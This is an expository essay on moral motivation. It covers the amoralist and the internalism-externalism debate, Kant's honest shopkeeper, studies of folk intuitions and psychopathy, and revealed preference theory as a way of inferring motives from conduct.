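# Inferring moral motivation from behaviour, and how conduct relates to stated values

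## What does it mean to have, or to lack, moral motivation?

Moral motivation is what moves people to do what they think is right, or to look after others for the sake of those others. Philosophers mostly ask how judging an act right connects with doing it. Psychologists more often ask what people ultimately want when they behave well. Both have to work from what people do and what they say about themselves, and these often disagree. Many people fall short of the values they profess and some, more surprisingly, do better than them.

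In an imaginary case, a man tells his friends that he has no morals, and he means it. He later learns that he will receive a large sum of money if a certain stranger dies. He has a loaded gun and a clear shot, and he is confident that nobody will ever connect him with the death. He aims at the stranger but cannot pull the trigger. After a while he puts the gun away and goes home.

Whether he was wrong about himself depends on what he meant by "I have no morals", which could mean several things.

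### What "no morals" could mean

He might mean that he has no moral beliefs and thinks nothing is right or wrong. The philosopher Joel Marks defended Kantian ethics in a magazine column for ten years, then announced in 2010 that he had given up morality. In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)*, he reasons that moral commands would need a commander, and that since there is no God, there are no moral commands. He no longer thinks that experimenting on live animals is wrong, or that it is permissible, since that is a moral notion too, but he still dislikes it. He still wants animals not to suffer or die for trivial purposes, and argues for vegetarianism on that basis. *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)* adds that someone with no moral beliefs could want a neighbour's welfare more than his own, enough to sacrifice himself for her. This is one man's account of himself, so it is poor evidence of how such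 people behave, but it does show that a person can drop every moral belief and still care about others without contradicting himself.

Or the man might mean that he doesn't care about others, and that a stranger's death is nothing to him. This can be true of someone with firm moral beliefs. Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes an honest man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own so well. He helps people anyway, because he thinks it is his duty. In this respect he is the opposite of Marks, who has the concern but not the beliefs.

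It is also possible that the man with the gun has moral beliefs that do not move him. He would agree that murder is wrong, but this would motivate him no more than agreeing that Paris is in France. Philosophers who write about motivation reserve the word "amoralist" for such a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes him as apparently rational and strong-willed, and as seeming to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent". Motivational internalists and externalists have long disputed whether he could exist. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, at least in a rational or normal person, while externalists hold that it motivates only if the person also has a suitable desire.

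Outside that dispute, people use "amoralist" more loosely, for anyone who rejects or ignores morality. Glover (1999), in *Humanity*, uses it for sceptics about "ought", and notes that they may have generous impulses and care about other people. Glover thinks the generous ones are not much of a problem in practice, and that the amoralists people hope to refute are the ruthlessly selfish ones.

In ordinary speech, "I have no morals" often just means that the speaker behaves badly, for example by cheating at cards or being unfaithful to his wife. The remark is then compatible with all three possibilities and with others, since people do wrong in many ways. Aristotle suggested two basic kinds of immorality, wickedness and moral weakness, and Milo (1984) argues in *Immorality* for at least six.

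### Judging, being moved, and acting

A moral judgement is a person's view that an act is right or wrong, whether or not they act on it. Philosophy teachers see many moral judgements that nobody acts on. *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality* describes students discussing Peter Singer's argument that starving children in East Bengal do not differ in any relevant way from a child drowning in front of them. Some students reject the conclusion that they must help, without much of a reason. Many more appear to accept it, and so seem to have made a moral judgement, but then do nothing.

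A person has moral motivation when a moral judgement, or concern for others for their own sake, moves him to some degree, even if not enough to make him act. Suppose a woman thinks she ought to keep a promise, even though this means she cannot help a stranger in need. Ordinarily she will feel some pull towards keeping it. If she decides that helping the stranger matters more, the pull ordinarily shifts towards helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this shift as part of the basic phenomenon that a theory of moral motivation has to explain.

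A person's stated values are what he says he cares about or holds to be right, including any claim that he has no morals. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, mentions a familiar type of student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in people's faces and preaches that everyone should be selfish, but then loses sleep helping his classmates. His stated value is selfishness, and he may well believe what he preaches. But stated values can also be a pose, or a phrase picked up from friends, so they are not the same as moral judgements, even when the words match.

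Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a teacher who stays on the couch in front of the television while judging that it is really time to start grading papers. In Donald Davidson's standard definition, from 1970, a person acts this way if he does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The judgement need not be moral, or even correct. Richard Holton has argued that ordinary people use the phrase to mean giving up a resolution. For example, I resolve on Monday to run on Tuesday because I expect to feel lazy, and on Tuesday I feel lazy and don't run. Davidson's sense is more useful for thinking about moral motivation because it describes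 someone who still holds the judgement when he acts against it.

A person can have a moral motive without acting on it. One of Singer's students may feel nothing for the children, while another may want to give but want a holiday more. Their bank statements will look the same. The difference would show, if at all, in facts the statements don't record, such as whether the second student would have given if it had cost less. Hardly anyone now disputes that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. Even philosophers who think that moral judgement always brings some motivation accept that stronger desires can override it, and that depression can defeat it altogether.

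R. M. Hare, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, resisted part of this. Hare thought that moral judgements exist to guide conduct, so sincerely accepting "I ought to do this" involves telling oneself to do it, and anyone who sincerely tells himself to do it will do it if he can. So a person who can act but doesn't has either not made the judgement or made it only in what Hare called an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning that other people would say he ought to. If Hare is right, a person's free choices settle what his principles are, rather than only giving evidence of them.

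People do seem to act against judgements they really hold, without losing control of themselves. In J. L. Austin's example, ice cream is served at dinner in exactly one segment per guest, and Austin takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. He remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Davidson admitted that nobody can prove such actions exist, but was absolutely certain that they do. This seems about right, because although Hare can always redescribe the case, the redescription becomes less believable the more ordinary the case is.

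### The honest shopkeeper

A person can also do exactly what is right for reasons that have nothing to do with its being right.

A standard example comes from Kant. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so he doesn't overcharge children or other inexperienced customers. He treats people honestly, but where there is a lot of trade, a prudent shopkeeper will do that anyway because it is profitable. Kant sees no reason to suppose that this man acts from principles of honesty or out of love for his customers. In Kant's terms, he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. Velleman compares him with a second shopkeeper who also gives correct change, but who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because it is forbidden.

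Kant thinks the shopkeeper's motive matters even when he gives the right change, because good conduct without a moral ground is precarious. On his view, a motive like profit will now and then produce right actions, but more often wrong ones. Arpaly thinks this is not the whole story. Even in a world where some invisible hand made the profit motive reliably produce right actions, the shopkeeper's fair pricing would still look like an accident. It is similarly an accident when someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a great novel, because what draws him to the book has nothing to do with what makes it good. On Arpaly's account, a person deserves moral credit for a right act only if he did it for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper prices fairly for profit, so he deserves no moral credit for it.

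### Does sympathy count?

The shopkeeper's motive is not a moral one, and few people dispute this. It is harder to say whether a man who helps people because he feels for them has a moral motive.

Kant describes people so sympathetic by nature that they delight in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or advantage. He says their help is amiable and deserves praise and encouragement, but has no true moral worth. He puts it on the same footing as acting from a love of honour, which also does good when it happens to aim at something beneficial. Kant then supposes that grief clouds such a person's mind, so that other people's distress no longer moves him. If he overcomes this numbness and helps them anyway, solely from duty, Kant says his action has moral worth for the first time.

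Arthur Schopenhauer came to nearly the reverse conclusion. He held that compassion, which Kant had set aside as mere inclination, is moral motivation itself. According to Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer's Compassionate Morality*, he thought only three basic incentives move human beings: egoism, the desire for one's own well-being; malice, the desire for another's woe; and compassion, the desire for another's well-being. He believed everyone has all three, in very unequal proportions. Mannion (2019), in *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality*, explains that Schopenhauer was looking for a genuinely moral incentive, free of selfishness and as far as possible from malice, and found it in compassion (*Mitleid* in German).

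PhilPapers' *Moral Motivation* describes the modern form of a dispute that is still unresolved, over whether moral motivation is a desire to do whatever one believes is right or something more direct, such as empathy. Michael Smith has argued that good people care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a fetish. David Copp and others reply that a person can have both kinds of motivation. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a wish to help that grew out of a wish to be moral may later persist without it.

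Arpaly describes a case that raises a different problem for the sense of duty. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing people is not in general wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. A moral judgement certainly moves Ron, but Arpaly gives him no credit for it, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. Evidently someone can have a moral motive without deserving praise for it, and much of the argument between Kant's followers and their critics is about when praise is deserved.

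Psychologists can sort motives by what a person ultimately wants without first deciding whether duty or sympathy counts as moral. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) distinguishes egoism, which aims to benefit oneself; altruism, which aims to benefit another person or persons; collectivism, which aims to benefit a group; and principlism, which aims to uphold a moral principle. A volunteer at a food bank might want a line on her CV, want certain hungry families to eat, want her town to do better, or think that fairness demands her help. The broad definition of moral motivation includes both altruism and principlism. Kant would accept only principlism, and only when the person acts on the principle because it is her duty. A man who is stopped from shooting a stranger by pity therefore shows a moral motive by Schopenhauer's standard and the broad definition,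 but not by Kant's.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who infers motives from conduct may credit a person with a moral motive he lacks, as when a customer admires the honesty of a shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business. Kant thought that nobody could ever rule this mistake out, even in his own case. A man may examine himself as strictly as he can and find no motive except duty that could explain a great sacrifice, yet the real motive may still have been "some covert impulse of self-love". *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) reports experiments that give this suspicion some support. They found little evidence that people want to be moral, and considerable evidence that people want to appear moral, which Batson calls moral hypocrisy.

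The other mistake is to overlook a moral motive that someone has. A stronger motive may have outweighed it, as perhaps happened with some of Singer's students. Or the person may deny having it, like the student with his copy of *Atlas Shrugged*.

We can credit people with moral motives they lack or overlook motives they have, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Someone who demanded certainty before crediting anybody with a moral motive would never be fooled by a shopkeeper who is honest only for profit, but he would also fail to credit shopkeepers who are honest on principle. A person's own account of his motives can mislead in either direction. Kant worried about people who flatter themselves that their motives are nobler than they are. A man who says he has no morals is not doing that, but he may enjoy thinking of himself as tougher than his neighbours.

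## Can someone judge an act wrong and not be moved at all?

Suppose the man with the gun had instead told his friends, "I know murder is wrong, but that means nothing to me." How they should interpret this depends on whether a moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. If it does, and the man really is indifferent to murder, then he doesn't judge it wrong, and he is either insincere or confused about what "wrong" means. If it doesn't, he may be telling the truth about both his judgement and his indifference, because he lacks a desire, such as the desire to do right or to spare the stranger.

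The answer also affects what his friends can conclude from his moral opinions. An internalist would say that if they are sure he sincerely thinks murder is wrong, they can infer that he has at least some motive not to commit it, even if he denies having one. An externalist would say they need separate evidence of the motive.

The dispute is only about a complete absence of motivation, so both sides can account for a man who agonises for an hour before pulling the trigger.

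### Internalism with and without conditions

Strong, unconditional internalism is the claim that nobody can judge an act wrong without having at least a slight motive not to do it. Bromwich defends this version in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* and illustrates its appeal with an example. Just before the polls close on Election Day, someone convinces a friend that he morally ought to vote. The friend replies that, now that the question is settled, he is going home to bed. He says he knows he ought to vote but doesn't see why this gives him any motive to do it. Most people would find this baffling and wonder whether he had really agreed.

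Externalists think there could be people like this friend who mean what they say. Hare's answer, that amoralists use "wrong" only in inverted commas, works well for some of them. An unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it that. The answer is less convincing for someone who has nothing to gain and can discuss hard moral cases as well as anybody, because such a person surely understands the word.

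Bromwich doubts even this, and borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as his neighbours, but he believes that they are works of art or religious artefacts and that most of them would collapse under any real weight. He applies the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is, and Bromwich argues that an amoralist could likewise apply "wrong" to all the right acts without understanding wrongness. The comparison is a little strained, because anyone could discover Albert's strange beliefs by talking to him about furniture, whereas an amoralist need have no strange beliefs about morality. Bromwich grants this difference and uses Albert only to show that externalists cannot simply assume that the amoralist understands wrongness.

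Other internalists adopt a weaker view, usually because of depression. A mother with postpartum depression may firmly believe that neglecting her baby is wrong and still be unable to bring herself to feed it regularly. Telling her that she doesn't really think neglect is wrong would be harsh and probably false. Michael Smith therefore defends a conditional form of internalism, on which a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, for example through depression or weakness of will. Jamie Dreier instead limits the claim to people who are psychologically normal.

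These conditions make internalism more believable but less precise. Milevski, in *The challenge of amoralism*, observes that the usual list of things that make people practically irrational (rage, grief, passion, distraction, illness) ends with "and so on". If the list includes every state that stops a judgement from motivating someone, conditional internalism is true but empty, since it says only that moral judgements motivate people except when they don't. To apply it to a real case, an observer would need evidence that a person is depressed or irrational other than the fact that his judgement doesn't move him.

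### Why motives follow judgements

Smith's main argument starts from an observation both sides accept, that when people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes joins the protest line outside a clinic, until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would then expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. An internalist can explain this easily, because if the motive comes with the judgement, Jones will lose it when she changes her mind.

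An externalist has to find a desire that would change direction whenever Jones changed her mind. A desire to protect the unborn would not work, since it could easily outlast her old opinion. Smith thinks only the general desire to do the right thing fits, and he calls that motive a fetish.

Externalists reply that they need no such fetish. David Copp points out that Jones might be disposed to want whatever she judges right, without any standing desire about rightness in general. Sigrun Svavarsdottir accepts a desire to be moral, but thinks it works in the background, helping to turn a judgement into a wish to act. A woman comforting a friend need not think "it's the right thing to do". Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, adds that a judgement and a motive can have a common cause. Horror at survivors' accounts of Hiroshima may lead a reader both to conclude that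 bombing civilians is wrong and to want to oppose it, without either producing the other.

David Brink replies more generally that if sympathy is deep and widespread in human psychology, most people will want to do much of what they think morality requires, so their motives will be predictable without being necessary. Similarly, people who have not eaten all day reliably want food, but nobody infers that someone who isn't hungry must be wrong about when he last ate. Smith's argument shows that judgement and motive are dependably linked, but it gives much less support to the claim that the link could never fail.

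Svavarsdottir thinks we should settle particular cases by asking what best explains a person's conduct. In her example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. Patrick could help another such stranger at no apparent risk but has not tried. When Virginia confronts him, he tells her rather wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with the plight of strangers. He agrees that he ought to help, but cannot be bothered. He may be agreeing only to get rid of her, he may be depressed, or he may mean exactly what he says.

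An unconditional internalist rules out the last explanation, that Patrick makes the moral judgment but is not moved by it, before learning anything about him. Svavarsdottir argues that anyone who wants to exclude a hypothesis in advance must give a reason for doing so. This seems a sound rule for inferring motives from conduct, although it leaves open whether the last explanation is ever true.

A harder case for internalists is a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she morally ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and after twenty years it would be odd to say she doesn't know what "ought" means. Some internalists now say that her judgement still counts as moral because her earlier judgements moved her. Others require only that beliefs of that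 kind motivate people in her community. Both versions are consistent with the example, but under them an observer can no longer infer from a person's present indifference that her moral judgement is insincere, which is the inference that made internalism useful to observers.

### Singer's students again

Patrick and the aid worker are invented examples. In *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, David Sackris prefers to argue from his own students, many of whom seem to accept Singer's conclusion about famine relief but do nothing, even though they could donate from their phones straight after class. When he asks at the next class whether anyone has given up a daily latte for famine relief, the students answer no.

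According to Sackris, an internalist can say that the students are practically irrational, that they haven't made real moral judgements, or that their motivation is too weak to make them act. He finds the first option too sweeping, since it would make most people irrational. He finds the second suspicious because teachers don't deny that students are making real moral judgements when they condemn torture by the state, although students can do just as little about that in the classroom. He thinks the third is the most plausible but objects that nobody can check it. Elinor Mason calls this third position "weakest internalism" and sees no reason to prefer it to externalism without an independent argument for it.

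The students' behaviour gives externalists little support either. Sackris reports that they squirm in their seats when he points out the frivolous things they spend money on, and people who felt nothing would not squirm. He adds that externalists nearly always choose examples in which the victim is far away or the principle is abstract. He has never found one in which a professor of moral philosophy, on his way to lecture, judges that he ought to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond and walks on without the slightest inclination to do it. Sackris suspects that "moral judgement" covers several psychological states, some of which always move people while others may not.

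That may be so, but his impressions of his students don't show it. The students have a grade at stake, and some may say they agree with Singer because that is easiest.

Milevski makes a related point against externalists. Nobody can measure motivation directly, and people's reports of it are poor evidence because some motives are embarrassing and others escape notice. How intense a desire feels is also an unreliable guide to its strength. A morally upright psychiatrist may feel an intense urge to sleep with a patient, yet have a stronger desire that they feel faintly or not at all. So a person who feels nothing at the thought of famine may still have some motive to relieve it. Milevski concludes that externalists cannot show that someone has no motivation at all. The same difficulty prevents internalists from showing that some motivation is always present.

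### What ordinary people say about the unmoved

Some researchers have asked people with no stake in the philosophical dispute about amoralists. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85% said yes. This seemed to support externalism, but when Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people online, only 48% said yes (*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, 2014).

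They also thought John was a bad example, since he might have some faint motive left out of the story, and readers might credit him with understanding because they want to blame him for murder. So they wrote a story about Anna, who lacks compassion and empathy and is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has no impulse at all to take it and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which she gets.

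The researchers asked some readers whether Anna understands that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, and others whether she believes it. They also varied the explanation for her indifference, and in one version she cared but gave in to a preference for a black phone over a white one. Each percentage below comes from a separate group of 33 to 88 people.

| Anna's situation | "She understands it is wrong" | "She believes it is wrong" |
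| --- | --- | --- |
| She struggles with herself, then takes the phone she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has left her listless and indifferent | 81% | 70% |
| She is indifferent because she lacks empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She is indifferent and the story gives no reason | 55% | 36% |
| She is indifferent and calls acts "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% |

Björnsson and colleagues think that most people have a broadly internalist idea of moral belief. Nearly half of participants did say that the unempathetic Anna believes her choice is wrong, but almost the same share said so when she was merely copying how other people use the word "wrong". Few philosophers would call that a moral judgement, so the researchers give these answers little weight.

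The figures also allow another reading. People credit Anna with a moral belief fairly readily when a personal crisis explains her indifference, and much less readily when nothing does. An externalist could say that this is a reasonable inference. Moral beliefs usually come with motives, so a missing motive is a reason to doubt the belief until something else explains it. The researchers tried to prevent this reading by stating that Anna classifies her choice as wrong, but a reader may well think that a person can classify an act as wrong without believing that it is.

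People more readily say that an amoralist understands that an act is wrong than that she believes it. This may be an accident of wording, if by "understands" they mean only that she knows what society condemns. To rule this out, Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, used two acts on which society has no agreed view, smoking marijuana and having an abortion to avoid parenthood. He kept only the 77 of 400 readers who themselves thought the act wrong. They were still more willing to say that the amoralist understood this than that she believed it.

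In a second study, 307 people read about Jane, who pays $15 for $150 headphones that rang up at the wrong price. She agrees with her friend Sandy that this is wrong but says she doesn't care. Afterwards Sandy takes a nap. Readers said that Sandy, while asleep, both understood and believed that Jane had done wrong, so they were willing to attribute beliefs to people who weren't thinking about them at the time. But they tended to deny that Jane herself believed she had done wrong.

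Shields then asked the reverse question. He told 139 people either that Jane understood the purchase was wrong or that she believed it was, and asked how she felt. Those who read "believed" were somewhat more inclined to think she felt bad, guilty or regretful. The effect was small, and it was clearer in the headphones story than in a similar one about a stolen $20 bill. It suggests that in everyday speech "she believes it's wrong" partly means that it bothers her. If so, a man can say "I know it's wrong, but I don't care" without sounding confused because he says "know" rather than "believe".

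None of this shows which idea of moral judgement is better, and philosophers are as divided as everybody else. Björnsson and colleagues cite a survey of 102 specialists in which 45 accepted or leaned towards internalism and 37 externalism.

### Are psychopaths real amoralists?

Psychopathy is the most popular real-life candidate. Psychologists use the word for a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. A psychopath would be a counterexample to unconditional internalism only if they made genuine moral judgements and had no motivation at all to act on them. Most of the research has tested only whether the judgements are genuine.

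James Blair's influential study in the 1990s used a test that psychologists had developed for children. From the age of about three, children say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. They treat the first rule as conventional and the second as moral. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. One explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't see the victim's suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say. If psychopaths really cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones, they are not a counterexample to internalism, because their "moral judgements" don't qualify as real ones.

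But Blair's subjects were in secure hospitals and had good reason to seem reformed, so they may have condemned everything, including talking in class. Blair himself suggested a similar explanation. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to say which, so that calling everything wrong no longer helped. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, as did intelligence. Much of the apparent deficit in Blair's study may have come from his subjects' wish to seem reformed.

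Other tests also find small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some posed dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will kill five people. Others scored the reasons people gave or ranked when thinking about a moral problem. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, which means psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

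An unusual answer on these tests is not obviously a moral defect. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as atypical, but many moral philosophers would make the same choice. But the results make it unlikely that psychopaths in general have little idea of right and wrong.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible than other people did, and suggested that psychopaths fail to appreciate what the harm is like for the victim. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm when deciding whether something is wrong, with a correlation of −0.26. So psychopaths may know the moral rules but care less about harm, which is one of the main reasons for those rules.

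Maaike Cima and colleagues thought in 2010 that psychopaths make normal moral judgements but don't act on them, because psychopathic offenders had given much the same answers to dilemmas as other people. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether it was acceptable to sacrifice someone and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This pattern fits externalism, but the students were only imagining what they would do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found no meaningful link between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, though separate components of psychopathy did predict those decisions.

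A psychopath who calls an act wrong may also be reporting other people's standards, as Hare would suspect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, discusses a study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. If a test's only question is "Is this wrong?", researchers cannot tell whether a person is answering from their own standards or society's.

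It is also unclear whether psychopaths are unmoved. Rasmus Larsen and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and, as Sackris reports, found no empirical support for the common belief that psychopaths are remorseless, unempathetic or otherwise morally incapable. This finding undermines both the internalist's dismissal of psychopaths as people who cannot make moral judgements and the externalist's assumption that they don't care.

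The philosopher Adina Roskies prefers a different group, people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain. Many of them reason normally about moral questions but have trouble acting on their conclusions. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as a sign that they have no motivation. Her critics doubt that the patients' moral judgements are genuine and that their motivation is gone. People who are injured early in life can become violent, while those injured as adults generally don't. Those injured as adults may still be restrained by moral judgements they made before the damage, or they may just have kept their habits.

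### Can evidence settle the question?

Many internalists would say that none of this research could refute them, because their claim is about what counts as a moral judgement. If someone found a psychopath with faultless moral reasoning and no motivation, they would conclude that he was not making moral judgements. Externalism can be equally hard to refute with data. Russ Shafer-Landau points out that externalists need only the possibility of a single moral judgement that fails to motivate, so finding no amoralists anywhere in the world would not prove them wrong.

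Jesse Prinz replies that internalism can be a claim about psychology. He argues that moral judgements consist of emotions and that emotions motivate, so moral judgements motivate too. He cites brain scans that show people entering emotional states when they make moral judgements, and experiments in which disgust made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that emotions might merely accompany moral judgements, as one would expect given how much morality matters to people. The evidence fits that view equally well, but further research could help to test Prinz's claim.

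Suppose a man calls murder wrong, reasons well about it, and has no motive at all to avoid it. An internalist will deny that he is making a moral judgement and an externalist will say that he is, but they agree on everything that would help predict what he will do next. For anyone trying to work out another person's motives, it is more useful to ask how often people who sincerely call an act wrong are completely indifferent to doing it than whether such people are making moral judgements. So far nobody has produced a clear case of such indifference.

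Kauppinen suggests that each side is right about a different state of mind. A moral belief is like any other opinion, and someone may hold it without being moved. A person has a moral intuition when an act strikes them as wrong, and Kauppinen thinks this is an emotional experience that moves people by its nature, though other things can defeat it. The two can conflict. A committed utilitarian may believe that a doctor should secretly kill one healthy passer-by to save five patients with his organs, and still have the intuition that the killing is wrong. On this view, the man who says that the wrongness of murder means nothing to him could be right that his belief doesn't move him, and still feel reluctant when he takes aim.

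## Why can one act be explained by many motives?

The man with the gun says he has no morals, but he gives up a large sum of money rather than shoot a stranger, even though he thinks nobody would find out if he did. It is natural to trust his action over his words. Hare (1952) opens *The Language of Morals* by claiming that the surest way to learn a person's moral principles is to study what he does. He can profess anything in conversation, but his choices show which principles he really holds. On this view, the man's friends should ignore his remark and credit him with a principle against killing.

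Economists have a similar idea called revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what someone chooses rather than what he says. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking at length about composers and concertos while a friend looks at Stafford's Spotify account and sees that he played Taylor Swift for 847 hours last year. People also say they want independent bookshops in their town, but order their books online until the shops close.

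Paul Samuelson began this approach in 1938. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), economists at the time analysed what people buy in terms of preference and utility, but most thought utility could not be measured. Samuelson wanted to do without utility and work only with restrictions on observable choices. The basic restriction is consistency, meaning that someone who picks x over y should not then pick y over x. Later economists showed how to construct a utility function that fits a finite list of consistent choices and use it to predict new ones.

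This may be enough to forecast butter sales. But the friends of the man with the gun want to know why he didn't shoot, and a record of his choices is much less useful for that.

### What consistent choices leave out

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) argues that revealed preference theory makes everyone look self-interested by definition. If you choose x and reject y, the theorist says you prefer x. Your utility is then defined as a number that is higher for x than for y, so you can hardly avoid maximising it unless your choices are inconsistent. In what Sen calls "this enchanted world of definitions", an egoist, an altruist and a militant devoted to his class all appear to be maximising their own utility.

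Even inconsistency is hard to establish. Someone who takes an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday may be inconsistent, but his tastes may have changed or he may like variety.

Sen traces the approach to the idea that the only way to understand someone's real preferences is to examine their choices, an idea he says is not limited to economists. He thinks there are other sources of information about what people want, and that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

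Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. He calls it sympathy if knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen calls action based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because other people's pain hurts the sympathetic person, who may feel better by helping them.

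Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each give £100 to a campaign against torture. Ann has read the reports and is too upset to sleep. Ben isn't upset but thinks torture is wrong. Carl is standing for the local council and wants his name on the donor list. Each has revealed a preference for giving £100 over keeping it, but we can't infer their different motives from the payments alone.

Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the benefit she expects. On this view, an observer could not separate Ann from Ben by finding out how much better each of them expected to feel. Ben may expect to feel pleased with himself after giving, but that need not be why he gives. Ann may expect to sleep better, but that relief may be a side effect of what she wants, which is for the torture to stop. If so, she is concerned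 for the victims for their own sake, which counts as moral motivation on the broad definition, whereas wanting only a good night's sleep would not.

The donors' further choices would help distinguish their motives. If the campaign stopped publishing its list of donors, Carl would probably stop giving, and if Ann cared only about sleep, she might be just as happy to cancel her newspaper as to donate. Psychologists have designed experiments that use such choices to infer motives. But these inferences depend on what the donors believe. Carl might keep giving after the list became private if he expected someone to leak it.

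### The same act with different beliefs

Hare holds that a decision can involve both a principle of conduct and a belief about what one would be doing. For example, if I keep quiet at dinner because a remark would be false, I act on a principle against saying what is false, and I must also believe that the remark is false. Someone watching me sees only that I keep quiet. I might equally be following a rule against boring the other guests because I believe the remark is dull.

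Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will wrongly predict what she does at her next meal.

In the case of the gun, changing the assumed belief can reverse the inferred desire. If a man shoots a stranger for money, we would normally conclude that he cares little about the stranger's life. But he may have thought the gun was loaded with blanks, or he may have thought the stranger was about to blow up a bus and fired out of concern for the passengers. Likewise, a man who doesn't fire may suspect that the offer of money is a hoax. The original case excludes some of these possibilities by stating what the man believes, but in real life nobody tells us this.

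He may also want to fire but fail because his hand is shaking too much or he has forgotten the safety catch. His behaviour depends on his desires, beliefs and abilities together, but an observer sees only the behaviour. This is an example of underdetermination, because the same behaviour fits several combinations of belief, motive and ability.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because of problems like this. He says they were right to want testable theories, but wrong to conclude that they must avoid mentioning unobservable mental states. Game theory shows the difficulty, because a player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do, and she cares about outcomes that she cannot choose by herself. Similarly, a voter may badly want one candidate to win, but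 she can only choose how to mark her ballot.

Hausman (2024) argues instead, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, that a preference is a person's ranking of the options in light of everything that matters to her. On this view, preferences are states of mind rather than patterns of behaviour, but the view still doesn't separate moral motives from others. If the man with the gun ranks going home above shooting, his ranking may reflect pity, principle, squeamishness or all three.

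*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) responds to this kind of criticism. It accepts that economists must take account of beliefs, but only when they describe the options. On this view, the option Sam chose was eating what she took to be avocado cream. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit the person's beliefs and to include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present or absent. Thoma's example is someone who drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting that day and wants to keep her nerves down. An economist can record that she chooses coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, and treat that pattern as her preference.

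Beck objects that the features that change a person's choice are the ones that motivate her, so an economist who has to find out which features matter is in effect asking about motives. The objection has some merit, but the economist could presumably discover that meetings make a difference without knowing that nerves are the reason.

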